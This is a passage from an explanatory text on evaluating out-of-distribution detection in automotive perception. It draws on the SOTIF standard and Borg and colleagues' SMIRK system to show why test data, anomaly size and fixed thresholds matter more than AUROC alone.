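Test data most need to be representative in the type of change they contain. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard known as SOTIF (Safety of the Intended Functionality), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, for example because the perception system can't cope with its surroundings. Borg and colleagues, who worked with it while it was still a candidate standard, say its process involves testing known hazardous scenarios, searching for unknown ones and estimating the remaining risk. They add that standards such as SOTIF set high-level requirements and leave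 each organisation to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

Borg and colleagues infer from the standard's definition of an operational scenario that their test scenarios must represent the diversity of real ones. They also require every OOD example to be something that could appear in the conditions they designed SMIRK for. Geometric shapes meet this requirement because Borg and colleagues defined those conditions using the simulator's catalogue. A manufacturer applying the same rule to a public road would need far more varied examples.

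Even when the type of change is right, the share of the image it occupies can make a score invalid. A cow that fills a photograph and a cow 80 metres ahead of a vehicle are both unknown to the detector, but the distant cow may barely change a whole-image score. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) addresses this by computing a Mahalanobis distance for each pixel. The results on RoadAnomaly21 show that a change of scene can still affect the per-pixel score.

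AUROC does not measure whether a fixed threshold will keep working. Suppose familiar scores are normally distributed and the threshold flags 5% of them. At ten frames per second, that is 1,800 flagged frames per hour. If rain raises every score by one standard deviation, the same threshold flags 26% of familiar frames, or about 9,300 per hour. AUROC stays the same if rain raises the scores of unfamiliar images by the same amount. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues set the threshold so that the number of rejected validation images roughly matched the number of outliers, which were all cylinders. That threshold later rejected the construction worker.

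An alarm can have opposite effects in different systems. In a car that slows down or hands control to the driver when it meets something unfamiliar, a false alarm causes inconvenience and perhaps a rear-end collision, while a missed anomaly may be fatal. In SMIRK, an alarm cancels braking, so a missed anomaly can cause the car to brake for a traffic cone, and a false alarm can cause it to hit a pedestrian.
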